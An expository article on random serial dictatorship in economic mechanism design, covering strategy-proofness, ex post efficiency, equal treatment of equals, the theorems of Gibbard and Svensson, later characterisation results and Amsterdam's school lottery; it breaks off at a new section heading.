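# Random serial dictatorship and its characterisation by strategy-proofness, efficiency and symmetry

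## How random serial dictatorship works and what the three axioms require

Random serial dictatorship (RSD), also called random priority, is a method of allocating indivisible objects without using money. People take turns in a random order, each choosing their favourite of the remaining objects. The method belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules turn people's reported preferences into outcomes. Its standard applications are dormitory rooms, public housing and school places, where the organisers cannot or will not use prices to decide who gets the most popular objects.

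RSD has three properties that organisers usually want. It never leaves people with objects they would rather trade among themselves, people who submit the same ranking face the same chances, and nobody can do better by misstating her ranking. Economists long suspected that no other method has all three. Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin proved this in 2001 for three people and three objects, but Christian Basteck and Lars Ehlers later found other methods with the same properties for every market with at least five people and five objects. Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026), in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, then worked out exactly which numbers of people and objects make RSD unique. The answers depend on how the properties are defined, and sometimes on whether a probability refers to one person's object or to the whole allocation.

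### The mechanism and a three-agent example

A market has n agents and m objects. Each agent can receive at most one object, and each object can go to at most one agent. Every agent ranks the objects without ties and prefers any object to receiving nothing. Some results change if agents may prefer receiving nothing to receiving some of the objects. The list of all agents' rankings is called a preference profile, written P. A market is balanced if it has as many objects as agents.

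In a serial dictatorship the agents choose in one fixed order σ. The agent at the head of the order takes her favourite object, the next agent takes her favourite among those left, and so on until the objects or the agents run out. If there are more agents than objects, the last n − m agents get nothing. Write SD<sub>σ</sub>(P) for the resulting assignment. RSD draws the order uniformly at random from all n! possible orders:

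$$\mathrm{RSD}(P)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\mathrm{SD}_{\sigma}(P).$$

Assignments can be added by writing each one as a table of zeros and ones, with a 1 where an agent receives an object. Averaging the tables gives each agent's probability of receiving each object.

Take three agents and three objects a, b and c. Agents 1 and 2 both rank a first, b second and c third. Agent 3 ranks b first, a second and c third. There are six orders:

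| Order | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | a | b | c |
| 1, 3, 2 | a | c | b |
| 2, 1, 3 | b | a | c |
| 2, 3, 1 | c | a | b |
| 3, 1, 2 | a | c | b |
| 3, 2, 1 | c | a | b |

Counting down the columns gives the probabilities:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Agent 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Agent 3 benefits from having an unusual favourite. She gets b if she chooses first or second. If she chooses last, both a and b are already gone, so she never gets a.

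Organisers can let the agents choose one by one, or they can collect complete rankings beforehand and have a computer choose for each agent in turn. Truthful agents get the same outcome either way, but the difference matters for obvious strategy-proofness, a stronger condition on incentives. The definitions below assume that agents submit rankings.

Running the mechanism takes almost no computation, since one random draw of the order is enough. Computing the probabilities is harder. Brandt, Greger and Romen (2023), in *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship*, cite two earlier proofs that even deciding whether an agent has any chance of getting a given object under RSD is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can decide this quickly in every large market.

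### Assignment matrices and lotteries over assignments

The table of probabilities above is an assignment matrix. A mechanism f gives such a matrix for each profile P, and the entry f(P)<sub>i,x</sub> is the probability that agent i receives object x. The probability that agent i receives nothing is 1 minus the sum of her row.

A matrix with rows and columns that all sum to 1 always corresponds to some lottery over whole assignments. This is the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, and it means that an organiser who has settled on such a matrix can actually carry it out. But the lottery need not be unique. Suppose all three agents rank a, b, c. RSD then puts probability 1/6 on each of the six ways of handing out the objects. An organiser could instead pick one of three assignments, each with probability 1/3:

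- agent 1 gets a, agent 2 gets b, agent 3 gets c
- agent 1 gets b, agent 2 gets c, agent 3 gets a
- agent 1 gets c, agent 2 gets a, agent 3 gets b

Every agent still has a one-in-three chance of getting each object, so the matrix is the same. Agents care only about the object they receive, so none of them has a reason to prefer one lottery to the other. Two mechanisms that give the same assignment matrix at every profile are welfare-equivalent, and most of the literature on RSD treats them as the same mechanism.

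Basteck (2025), in *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule*, works with lotteries over whole assignments rather than matrices. His fairness condition requires that if two agents have the same ranking, swapping their objects in any assignment gives an assignment with the same probability. The three-assignment lottery fails this condition, although its matrix gives all three agents the same probabilities. It puts probability 1/3 on the assignment in which agents 1, 2 and 3 get a, b and c, but probability zero on the one in which agents 1 and 2 swap objects. From here on, the axioms refer to matrices unless stated otherwise.

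### Ex post efficiency

An assignment is Pareto efficient at a profile if no other assignment gives some agent an object she likes better without giving another agent one she likes less. A mechanism is ex post efficient if, at every profile, some lottery over Pareto efficient assignments produces its assignment matrix.

An assignment is Pareto efficient at a profile P exactly when it is SD<sub>σ</sub>(P) for some order σ of the agents. Ben Zaquen and Holzman prove this lemma for any numbers of agents and objects, and much of the later theory rests on it.

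A serial dictatorship's outcome is efficient. Suppose instead that another assignment were at least as good for everybody and better for somebody, and consider the first agent to choose among those whose objects differ between the two assignments. Rankings have no ties, so she strictly prefers her new object. She did not take it when her turn came, so an earlier agent must already have taken it. But every earlier agent has the same object in both assignments, so the new assignment would give that object to two agents, which is impossible.

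For the other direction, we start with an efficient assignment and build an order that produces it. The main step is to show that at least one agent holds her favourite object. Suppose nobody did. If some agent's favourite belonged to nobody, she could take it without making anyone worse off. Otherwise, let each agent point at the agent who holds her favourite. Since there are finitely many agents, following the arrows eventually leads to a cycle. The agents on the cycle could trade so that each gets her favourite. Both cases contradict efficiency, so some agent holds her favourite object, and she goes first in the order. The assignment of the remaining objects to the remaining agents is also efficient, so the same argument finds the agent who goes second, and so on. If the objects run out, the remaining agents can follow in any order.

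In the three-agent example, the six orders produce only four different assignments. The other two possible assignments give a to agent 3 and b to agent 1 or agent 2, and in both, the holders of a and b would prefer to swap.

RSD is ex post efficient because it is a lottery over serial dictatorships. By the lemma, an ex post efficient mechanism must produce a weighted average of serial dictatorship outcomes at each profile, but the weights can be anything and can change from one profile to the next. RSD puts weight 1/n! on every order at every profile. Any other mechanism that satisfies all three axioms would have to use different weights.

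It is tempting to check ex post efficiency one entry at a time, by asking whether each agent with a positive chance of an object could get that object in some efficient assignment. That condition goes by the name of support efficiency, and it is weaker. Brandt and colleagues give an example with four agents. Agents 1 and 2 rank the objects a, b, c, d, and agents 3 and 4 rank them b, a, c, d. Consider this matrix:

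| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 (each) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Agents 3 and 4 (each) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Each positive entry in the matrix occurs in some efficient assignment. For example, agent 1 gets b if agent 2 chooses first and agent 1 second. But whoever chooses first takes her favourite, so every efficient assignment gives a to agent 1 or 2, or b to agent 3 or 4. These events all have probability zero in the matrix, so no lottery over efficient assignments can produce it. Brandt and colleagues also prove that the two conditions are equivalent in balanced markets with at most three agents. Support efficiency is still useful because it is a set of simple equations about single entries, and some uniqueness proofs need little more.

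### Equal treatment of equals, anonymity and symmetrisation

Equal treatment of equals requires that agents who report the same ranking receive the same lottery. Formally, if P<sub>i</sub> = P<sub>j</sub>, then f(P)<sub>i,x</sub> = f(P)<sub>j,x</sub> for every object x. No efficient deterministic mechanism can satisfy this, since two agents may want the same object and only one can have it. RSD satisfies it because each order of the agents can be paired with the order in which agents i and j exchange places. If i and j have the same ranking, i gets in one order exactly what j gets in the other. All orders are equally likely, so i and j have the same chance of receiving each object.

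Equal treatment of equals does not restrict the lotteries of agents whose rankings differ, even slightly. Anonymity is stronger and covers these agents too. It requires that renaming the agents renames their lotteries and changes nothing else, so two agents who exchange rankings also exchange lotteries. Anonymity implies equal treatment of equals because exchanging the names of two agents with the same ranking leaves the profile unchanged, so their lotteries must be equal. Neutrality is the corresponding condition for objects, requiring that renaming the objects renames them in the outcome and changes nothing else. RSD is anonymous because it draws all orders with the same probability, and neutral because agents choose by rank, regardless of the objects' labels.

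Brandt and colleagues use a two-agent rule to show that equal treatment does not imply the stronger conditions. When both agents have the same ranking, the rule follows RSD. When they disagree, agent 1 always gets object a, even if she prefers the other object. Equal treatment holds, since it applies only to the profiles where the agents agree, but the rule is neither anonymous nor neutral. It is also inefficient, because at one of the profiles both agents would rather trade. With two agents, any rule that satisfies equal treatment and the other two axioms must also be anonymous and neutral. In larger markets it is not obvious whether this holds, so it matters which fairness condition a theorem assumes. Terminology also varies. Pycia and Troyan, who characterised RSD by obvious strategy-proofness, say "symmetry" where this text says anonymity, while Brandt and colleagues call a rule symmetric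 if it is both anonymous and neutral.

Symmetrisation is a general way to make a mechanism fair. It treats agent 1, agent 2 and so on as roles and draws at random which person plays which role, so the result is always anonymous. RSD is the symmetrisation of a single serial dictatorship, in which the roles are places in the queue. Symmetrisation also preserves ex post efficiency and strategy-proofness, so applying it to any efficient and strategy-proof deterministic mechanism produces a mechanism with all three properties.

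A deterministic mechanism is non-bossy if an agent cannot change what others receive without changing what she receives herself. Serial dictatorships are non-bossy because an agent who takes the same object under two different reports leaves the same objects for those after her, and those before her have already chosen. A mechanism can be bossy if the first agent's report also determines the order of the others. For example, agent 1 might choose first, followed by agent 2 if she ranks a above b and by agent 3 if she ranks b above a. If her favourite is c, she gets c either way, but her ranking of a and b can change what the other two receive. This mechanism is still efficient and strategy-proof. Bade proved that symmetrising any efficient, strategy-proof and non-bossy deterministic mechanism gives RSD, which Basteck describes as the most general result of its kind. Any rival to RSD must therefore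 come from bossy mechanisms or from randomised ones.

### Strategy-proofness

Agents report rankings of objects but receive lotteries over them, so defining strategy-proofness requires a way to compare lotteries using only a ranking. Stochastic dominance provides one. Given an agent's ranking, let F<sub>k</sub>(p) be the probability that lottery p gives her one of her k best objects. Lottery p dominates lottery q if F<sub>k</sub>(p) ≥ F<sub>k</sub>(q) for every k from 1 to m. A mechanism is strategy-proof if, whatever the other agents report, each agent's lottery from reporting truthfully dominates, under her true ranking, her lottery from any false report.

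This has a direct meaning in terms of expected utility. Let u<sub>1</sub> > u<sub>2</sub> > … > u<sub>m</sub> > 0 be an agent's utilities for her objects from best to worst, with 0 for nothing, and set u<sub>m+1</sub> = 0. Rearranging the sum shows that her expected utility from p is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}(u_k-u_{k+1})\,F_k(p).$$

All the differences are positive, so a dominating lottery is at least as good for every utility function that fits the ranking. Conversely, if F<sub>k</sub>(p) is below F<sub>k</sub>(q) for some k, an agent who cares almost only about getting one of her k best objects prefers q. So strategy-proofness holds exactly when truth-telling maximises every agent's expected utility, whichever utility function fits her ranking.

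Many pairs of lotteries are not comparable. If an agent ranks a above b above c, her ranking does not determine whether she prefers getting b for certain to a coin flip between a and c. Strategy-proofness requires the lottery from a truthful report to be comparable with the lottery from any false report. A weaker condition would rule out only false reports whose lottery dominates the truthful one. The probabilistic serial mechanism, the best-known alternative to RSD, satisfies only this weaker condition.

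RSD is strategy-proof because every serial dictatorship is. In any given order, the agents before agent i choose without regard to her report, so she faces a fixed set of objects, and a truthful report gets her the best one in that set. If a false report would get her one of her k best objects, a truthful report does too. This holds in every order, so when the order is random, a truthful report gives her at least as high a chance of getting one of her k best objects as any false report.

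Stochastic dominance also defines ordinal efficiency, which is stronger than ex post efficiency. An assignment matrix is ordinally efficient if no other matrix gives every agent a lottery that is at least as good by stochastic dominance and gives some agent a better one. RSD is always ex post efficient but not always ordinally efficient. At some preference profiles, all agents would like to trade probabilities before the draw, even though nobody wants to trade objects after it.

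### Strategy-proofness as a condition on adjacent swaps

The definition compares a true ranking with every possible false one, and with m objects there are m! − 1 of those. An equivalent condition looks only at pairs of rankings that differ by a swap of two neighbouring objects. Suppose agent i's ranking has object x directly above object y, and a second ranking is the same except that y stands directly above x. Keep the other agents' reports fixed, and let p and q be her lotteries from the first and the second report. A mechanism is strategy-proof if and only if, in every such case:

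- q(y) ≥ p(y), so the chance of the object that moved up does not fall;
- q(z) = p(z) for every object z other than x and y;
- q(y) − p(y) = p(x) − q(x), so whatever y gains, x loses.

Brandt and colleagues trace this result to work by Allan Gibbard in 1977 on voting. The proof is short in both directions.

Assume first that the mechanism is strategy-proof, and let x be in position r of the first ranking. For every k except r, the k best objects are the same under both rankings. An agent with either ranking must not gain by reporting the other, which gives two opposite inequalities for the chance of getting one of the k best, so that chance is equal under p and q. Subtracting these chances for neighbouring values of k shows that every object other than x and y keeps its probability, and that x and y together keep theirs. For k = r the sets differ, because the second ranking has y in position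 r where the first has x. An agent whose true ranking is the second must have at least as high a chance of getting one of her r best objects by telling the truth as by reporting the first ranking. The r − 1 objects above y have the same total probability under both reports, so q(y) ≥ p(y).

Now assume the three conditions hold. An agent can turn her true ranking into any false one through a series of swaps between neighbouring objects, each of which moves an object above one she truly prefers. Under the conditions, each swap either shifts probability from a truly better object to a truly worse one or shifts nothing. So for every k, no swap raises her chance of getting one of her k truly best objects. The final lottery is therefore no better for her than the one she gets by reporting truthfully.

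Agent 3 in the earlier example shows the conditions at work. Agents 1 and 2 keep reporting a, b, c, and agent 3, whose true ranking is b, a, c, considers all six reports:

| Agent 3's report | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, a, c (the truth) | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| a, b, c | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| a, c, b | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| c, a, b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
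| c, b, a | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If she swaps a and b in her true ranking, her chance of a rises by 1/3, her chance of b falls by 1/3, and her chance of c stays the same. If she then swaps b and c, her chance of a stays at 1/3 while probability moves from b to c. No false report gives her a better chance of b, or of avoiding c, than the truth does.

Timo Mennle and Sven Seuken split the condition into three parts. The first is upper invariance, which their paper *Hybrid Mechanisms* (2013) describes as a guarantee that an agent cannot improve her chance of getting an object by reordering those she ranks below it. In the swap notation, the probabilities of all objects ranked above x and y stay fixed. Lower invariance fixes the probabilities of all objects ranked below x and y and, in markets with more agents than objects, the chance of receiving nothing. Swap monotonicity requires that if the swap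 changes the agent's lottery at all, the chance of y rises and the chance of x falls. A mechanism is strategy-proof if and only if it has all three properties.

Splitting strategy-proofness this way is useful in proofs because upper and lower invariance are equations, so a probability known at one profile can be carried over to the next. Swap monotonicity gives only an inequality, which restricts the probability without fixing it. Where that inequality is strict, the probabilities can change slightly without violating the axiom.

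### School places in Amsterdam

The Amsterdam school boards allocate places at secondary schools by a version of RSD. According to *Procesomschrijving Centrale Loting en Matching Amsterdam* (2025), the official description of the procedure by the boards' association, OSVO, the software gives each pupil a random lottery number, with number 1 the best. The pupil with number 1 gets her first choice. The software then goes down the numbers, and a pupil whose first choice is full gets her second choice if it has room, then her third, and so on. Each school has many places, but the procedure is essentially the same, since each pupil gets the school she ranks highest among those with a place left. OSVO also calls the method deferred acceptance with single tie-breaking. Deferred acceptance is an algorithm for markets in which schools also have priorities over pupils, and *Breaking Ties* (2021) confirms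 that it reduces to serial dictatorship when there are no priorities and all schools use the same ordering of pupils.

The real procedure departs from the pure mechanism in two ways. First, some pupils, including those from special primary education, have priority at their first-choice school. Second, pupils who qualify are guaranteed a place. If they get no place at any school on their list, the schools add up to 4% extra capacity for them, and if that is not enough, the boards negotiate. OSVO acknowledges that a pupil with a poor lottery number may in this way get a school she likes better than the one a pupil with a better number gets.

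The guarantee weakens strategy-proofness. Pupils heading for the two more academic tracks must list twelve schools to qualify for it. Mayesha Tasnim, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the Amsterdam system, told van den Beukel in an interview (*UvA-promovendus*, September 2026) that some parents put the four or so schools they want at the top, then fill the list with very popular schools that are unlikely to admit their child, in order to trigger the guarantee. She calculated that the guarantee breaks down if 60% of parents do this. None of this is a fault of RSD, because its theorems apply to the lottery without these additions.

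Tasnim also objected that the lottery can send two pupils each to the school the other wanted. By the lemma on efficient assignments, a single lottery order cannot do this by itself, because the pupil with the better number would have found a place at the school she preferred. It could happen if each school held its own lottery, or through the priorities and the guarantee.

*Smart Lotteries in School Choice* (2026) mentions that RSD is also used to allocate medical residents in Israel. Boston and New York City fill their selective public exam schools by serial dictatorship without the random draw, letting applicants choose in the order of a tie-breaker that is not a lottery. A non-random order is defensible where the organisers think that some applicants have a better claim than others.

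### What a characterisation theorem claims

RSD satisfies ex post efficiency, equal treatment of equals and strategy-proofness (the three axioms) for every number of agents and objects. A characterisation theorem would also establish the converse, that any mechanism f satisfying the axioms has f(P) = RSD(P) at every profile P. This uniqueness is up to welfare equivalence, because the axioms apply to matrices and different lotteries can have the same matrix. A single mechanism that satisfies the axioms but differs from RSD at one profile would refute the converse.

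The three-agent example shows how axioms can force a matrix. When all three agents report a, b, c, any mechanism that satisfies the three axioms must give each agent each object with probability 1/3. This is because efficiency in a balanced market requires that every agent receive an object, and equal treatment requires that agents with the same ranking have the same chances. If agent 3 then swaps a and b, her chance of c is still 1/3 by lower invariance. No efficient assignment at the new profile gives her a, so she gets b with probability 2/3. Agents 1 and 2 still report the same ranking, so they share the remaining probabilities equally, and each gets a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/6 and c with probability 1/3. The axioms alone therefore give the same matrix as the six orders.

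A full theorem needs an argument like this for every profile, and a balanced market has (n!)<sup>n</sup> profiles: 216 for three agents, 331,776 for four and about 25 billion for five. Few are as easy to handle as this one. Ex post efficiency and equal treatment restrict the matrix at one profile at a time, and only strategy-proofness connects different profiles. Where no two agents have the same ranking, equal treatment imposes no restriction, and a proof has to derive the probabilities from those at other profiles, one swap at a time.

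## 1977 to 1999: the theorems on random dictatorship and serial dictatorship

Two older theorems made it plausible that only RSD satisfies the three axioms. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that an efficient and strategy-proof voting rule that uses chance must pick a voter at random and adopt her favourite. Svensson (1999), in *Strategy-proof allocation of indivisible goods*, showed that serial dictatorships are the only deterministic allocation mechanisms with a similar set of properties. Neither theorem covers mechanisms that use chance to allocate objects, as RSD does.

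### Gibbard's random dictatorship theorem

In Gibbard's model, n voters choose one alternative from a finite set. Each voter submits a ranking without ties, and the rule turns the rankings into a lottery over the alternatives. The chosen alternative applies to every voter, whereas in allocation each agent gets her own object. Strategy-proofness means the same as in allocation. A rule is ex post efficient if it gives an alternative probability zero whenever all voters rank the same other alternative above it.

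A random dictatorship picks one voter at random and chooses her favourite alternative. Each voter i is picked with probability α<sub>i</sub>, which does not depend on the rankings. If there are at least three alternatives, every strategy-proof and ex post efficient rule is a random dictatorship. Gibbard credits this result to Hugo Sonnenschein and derives it from a more general theorem of his own.

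Anonymity then makes the weights equal. Suppose voter i ranks x first and everyone else ranks y first, so that x gets probability α<sub>i</sub>. If voters i and j exchange rankings, x gets α<sub>j</sub> instead. An anonymous rule must give x the same probability in both cases, so α<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>j</sub> for every pair of voters, and each weight is 1/n. The only remaining rule is to draw one ballot uniformly at random and choose the alternative ranked first on it.

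The theorem requires at least three alternatives. With only two, majority voting among three voters is efficient and strategy-proof but is not a random dictatorship. According to *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025), the theorem still holds if the rule only has to be strategy-proof for voters with certain kinds of utility function.

The choice of efficiency condition matters more. Suppose voter 1 has utilities 1, 0.9 and 0 for x, y and z, and voter 2 has utilities 0, 0.9 and 1. Drawing a ballot at random gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, and both would rather have y for certain. Gibbard proved that if the rule must never choose a lottery when all voters would prefer another, only a dictatorship by one fixed voter remains.

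### The idea of the proof

Gibbard's general theorem, which does not assume efficiency, is that every strategy-proof rule is a lottery over unilateral and duple rules. A unilateral rule depends only on one particular voter's ballot, and a duple rule always picks one of two fixed alternatives. For example, a group could draw two alternatives at random and hold a majority vote between them, which is strategy-proof but often inefficient.

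The proof starts from the conditions on adjacent swaps. Under these conditions, when voter k moves y from just below x to just above it, the only possible effect is to shift probability from x to y. The main step shows that the amount shifted depends only on k's own ranking and on how the other voters rank x against y.

To see why, suppose another voter j swaps a pair of neighbouring alternatives that is not the pair x and y. At least one of x and y lies outside j's pair. If y does, j's swap leaves the probability of y unchanged, whether or not k has made her swap, so k's swap adds the same amount to y before and after j's. If x does, the same argument applies to the amount x loses. A series of such swaps can change anything in the other voters' rankings except the order of x and y, and the effect of k's swap stays the same throughout.

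Gibbard then splits this effect into a part that depends on k's own ranking and a part that depends on how the voters order x and y. The first part yields the unilateral rules and the second yields the duple rules.

Efficiency excludes every rule in the mixture except dictatorships. A duple rule for x and y cannot have positive weight, because x and y must get probability zero when everyone ranks a third alternative above both. If a unilateral rule depends only on voter k, and all voters rank x above y, efficiency prevents the rule from picking y. The rule does not depend on the other voters' reports, so it never picks y when k ranks x above y. This holds for every such pair, so the rule always picks k's favourite.

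### Why the theorem does not carry over to allocation

We can describe allocation as voting by treating each whole assignment as an alternative. A market with four agents and four objects has 24 assignments, which can be ranked without ties in about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> ways. But an agent who cares only about her own object has just 24 possible rankings of the objects, and she is indifferent among the six assignments that give her the same one. Strategy-proofness applies only to the preferences agents can report, so it is a much weaker restriction here than in Gibbard's setting. Among markets with several agents, only the one with two agents and two objects has no such indifference, and its two assignments are too few for Gibbard's theorem to apply.

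Gibbard knew that his general theorem fails when voters can report ties, and his counterexample was a serial dictatorship. A fixed dictator narrows the alternatives to her favourites, and if there are several, a second voter, whom he calls the "prime henchman", chooses among them. Nobody can gain by misreporting. The rule is not unilateral, since the second voter's ballot sometimes matters. It cannot be a lottery that includes a duple rule, because any two alternatives both get probability zero when neither is among the dictator's favourites. Nor can it be a lottery that includes a unilateral rule controlled by anyone else, because the dictator would then sometimes miss out on her favourites.

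In the bossy mechanism from the previous section, agent 1's ranking of a and b decides who chooses after her. Suppose her favourite is c, and the other two agents both prefer a to b. If agent 1 swaps a and b in her report, she still gets c, but agents 2 and 3 exchange objects. All the probability therefore moves from one assignment to another, although neither gives agent 1 a or b. Gibbard's conditions would forbid this, but in allocation strategy-proofness allows it because agent 1 is indifferent between the two assignments. Basteck rules out such changes with an axiom in one version of his characterisation of RSD, which he describes as the counterpart of Gibbard's theorem.

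Treating the objects as alternatives does not work either, because the agents no longer share one lottery. In a serial dictatorship where agent 1 chooses first and agent 2 second, suppose agent 1 ranks c first and a second. Agent 2 can then raise her chance of a from 0 to 1 by moving a from just below b to the top of her ranking. If agent 1 swaps c and a, she takes a, and agent 2's move has no effect. So agent 1's swap of c and a changes the effect of agent 2's swap of a and b, which the main step of Gibbard's proof excludes.

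Anonymity also has to be adapted when it is carried over from voting to assignment. If agents 1 and 2 exchanged their rankings of whole assignments, agent 1 would be ranking assignments by what agent 2 receives, whereas agents in the model rank them only by what they receive themselves. Brandt and colleagues point out that the assignments have to be relabelled at the same time.

### Random dictatorship when voters have ties

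Random dictatorship extends naturally to voters with ties in their preferences. Voters take turns in a random order, each narrowing the remaining alternatives to her favourites, and one of the alternatives left at the end is chosen at random. This extension is RSD for voting. It remains strategy-proof and ex post efficient, but may no longer satisfy the voting counterpart of ordinal efficiency.

Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, give an example with four voters and four alternatives:

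| Voter | First choice | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and c, tied | b, d |
| 2 | b and d, tied | a, c |
| 3 | a | d, b, c |
| 4 | b | c, a, d |

RSD picks a and b with probability 5/12 each, and c and d with probability 1/12 each. All four voters would prefer a coin flip between a and b. Voter 3, for instance, would have a better chance of getting her favourite, the same chance of getting one of her top two, and no risk of c, her worst.

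Brandl and colleagues then show that, with at least four voters and four alternatives, no anonymous, neutral and strategy-proof rule that is efficient in this stronger sense agrees with random dictatorship whenever every voter has a single favourite. They assume only the weaker form of strategy-proofness, which the probabilistic serial mechanism satisfies in allocation.

The proof works through thirteen preference profiles. In the last, voters 1, 2 and 3 have c, b and a as their single favourites, and voter 4 ranks b, c, a, d. Random dictatorship chooses a, b and c with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The earlier profiles imply that if voter 4 pretended to be indifferent between b and c, the rule would choose each with probability 1/2. She would gain by lying, because she would have the same chance of b and no risk of a. To extend the result to larger elections, the proof adds voters who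 are indifferent among all alternatives, and alternatives that the original four voters rank last.

These conditions conflict only when ties are allowed, because random dictatorship meets them all without ties. The theorem does not directly settle what is possible in allocation, since it allows every pattern of ties, and only some of them occur in allocation.

### Svensson's theorem

Svensson proved that, in the same allocation problem, a deterministic mechanism is strategy-proof, non-bossy and neutral if and only if it is a serial dictatorship. In this setting, agents rank the objects without ties, there are at least as many objects as agents, and every agent must receive one object. Efficiency need not be assumed because it follows from the other conditions.

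The proof has three steps. The first shows that strategy-proofness and non-bossiness together imply a condition called Maskin monotonicity. Under this condition, if the mechanism selects an assignment μ, and the agents then change their reports so that every object an agent ranked below her own is still below it, the mechanism must select μ again. To prove this, we can change the reports one at a time. Suppose an agent got x before her report changed and gets a different object y after it. Her old ranking must put x above y, since otherwise an agent with that ranking would gain by submitting the new one. The new ranking must then also put x above y, so an agent with the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one. This contradicts strategy-proofness, so she must keep x. By non-bossiness, everyone else keeps their object too.

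The second step uses neutrality to find the order of the agents. When all agents submit the same ranking, they can be ordered by who receives the best object, who receives the second best, and so on. Changing the shared ranking only renames the objects, so by neutrality the order of the agents stays the same.

If there are more objects than agents, we must also show that the mechanism assigns the top n. If it does not, some unassigned object x is directly above an assigned object y in the common ranking. Let all agents swap x and y in their rankings. By Maskin monotonicity, the holder of y keeps it, since y has only moved up. But neutrality requires that she now get x, since the two objects have exchanged names, which is a contradiction.

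The third step extends the order to every profile. For any profile P, let μ be the result of the serial dictatorship in the order just found. Consider a single ranking that lists the first agent's object under μ, then the second agent's, and so on, with any leftover objects at the end. By the second step, if everyone reports this ranking, each agent receives her object under μ. The objects ranked below hers are those that were still available after she chose in the serial dictatorship. She chose her favourite available object, so her ranking in P also places them below it. By Maskin monotonicity, the mechanism therefore still selects μ when the agents report their rankings in P.

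Each axiom is needed. A mechanism that gives each agent in turn her least preferred remaining object is neutral and non-bossy but not strategy-proof. A mechanism in which agent 1 owns a, agent 2 owns b, and they swap if both want to lacks only neutrality. When both agents rank the same object first, its owner keeps it, so who gets her first choice depends on which object they both prefer.

Without non-bossiness, a mechanism for four agents can let agents 1 and 2 choose first and second, and let agent 3 choose before agent 4 only if agents 1 and 2 submitted identical rankings. The mechanism is strategy-proof because agents 1 and 2 cannot affect their own choices by changing the order of the other two. It is neutral because whether two rankings are identical does not depend on the objects' names. It is also efficient, but it is not a serial dictatorship because the order of the last two agents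 can change.

### Replacing neutrality or non-bossiness with fairness

Unlike neutrality, which requires equal treatment of objects, the fairness axiom in the RSD conjecture requires equal treatment of agents. Feng and Coreno (2026), in *Breaking Ties among Equals*, bring the deterministic theory closer to the conjecture by imposing conditions on how a mechanism treats agents with the same preferences. A deterministic mechanism cannot give two such agents the same object, but it can be consistent about which of them does better.

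Their main condition, fair treatment of equals, requires that, for each pair of agents, the same member gets the better object whenever the two submit the same ranking. Pairwise tie-breaking is weaker because it lets the favoured member depend on other agents' reports, though not on the ranking the pair shares. Non-wastefulness requires that nobody prefers an unassigned object to her own, which always holds in balanced markets.

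| Source | Axioms in addition to strategy-proofness | Mechanisms that satisfy them all |
|---|---|---|
| Svensson | Non-bossiness, neutrality | Serial dictatorships |
| Sen and Singh, as discussed by Feng and Coreno | Non-wastefulness, non-bossiness, neutrality when all rankings are identical | Serial dictatorships |
| Feng and Coreno | Non-wastefulness, fair treatment of equals | Serial dictatorships |
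| Feng and Coreno | Non-wastefulness, non-bossiness, pairwise tie-breaking | Sequential dictatorships |
| Feng and Coreno | Non-wastefulness, pairwise tie-breaking, identical-preference lower bound | Serial dictatorships |

The version by Sen and Singh (2026) holds because the proof above uses neutrality only at profiles where everyone submits the same ranking. They also determine which restricted sets of preferences the result still holds for.

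Fair treatment of equals makes non-bossiness unnecessary, as a short proof shows. The condition ranks the agents by who is favoured over whom. Suppose the agent at the top of this order does not get her favourite object. By non-wastefulness, some other agent has it. If that agent submits the top agent's ranking instead, she still gets the object by strategy-proofness, since it is now first on her list and her old report would secure it. The two agents now have the same ranking, but the one lower in the order has the better object, which contradicts the condition. So the top agent must get her favourite, and the same argument applies to the next agent and the remaining objects. Like equal treatment of equals in the RSD conjecture, the fairness axiom directly restricts only profiles where some agents submit the same ranking, and strategy-proofness extends the restriction to all other profiles.

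Pairwise tie-breaking allows sequential dictatorships, in which the objects already taken can determine who chooses next. For example, agent 2 might choose second if agent 1 takes a, and agent 3 might choose second otherwise. The identical-preference lower bound excludes this dependence. It requires that each agent do at least as well as she would if everyone shared her ranking. In the example, suppose agent 2 ranks a first and b second. If everyone shared her ranking, agent 1 would take a and agent 2 would get b. But if agent 1 takes b and agent 3 then takes a, agent 2 does worse.

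Feng and Coreno show that their first two results still hold when agents may prefer nothing to some of the objects, provided nobody has to accept an object she does not want. The result using the lower bound no longer holds, because agents who take nothing can change the order without leaving fewer objects for the others.

### The gap between deterministic and random mechanisms

These theorems single out serial dictatorships, which explains why many ways of randomising over deterministic mechanisms lead to RSD. They do not cover every mechanism that satisfies the three axioms, because ex post efficiency and strategy-proofness do not imply non-bossiness, neutrality or a fixed tie-breaking rule.

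Feng and Coreno cite a 2017 theorem by Marek Pycia and Utku Ünver that describes all efficient, strategy-proof and non-bossy deterministic mechanisms as forms of trade, in which the mechanism determines who controls which objects. But Brandt and colleagues knew of no description of all efficient and strategy-proof deterministic mechanisms, including bossy ones.

Gibbard's theorem shows that every efficient and strategy-proof random voting rule is a lottery over deterministic rules with the same two properties. Brandt and colleagues prove that, in balanced markets with at least three agents, some efficient and strategy-proof random mechanisms are not lotteries of this kind. Even a full description of the deterministic mechanisms would therefore not have been enough, and the random case has to be analysed directly.

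## 1996 to 2020: different deterministic mechanisms that become RSD when roles are drawn at random

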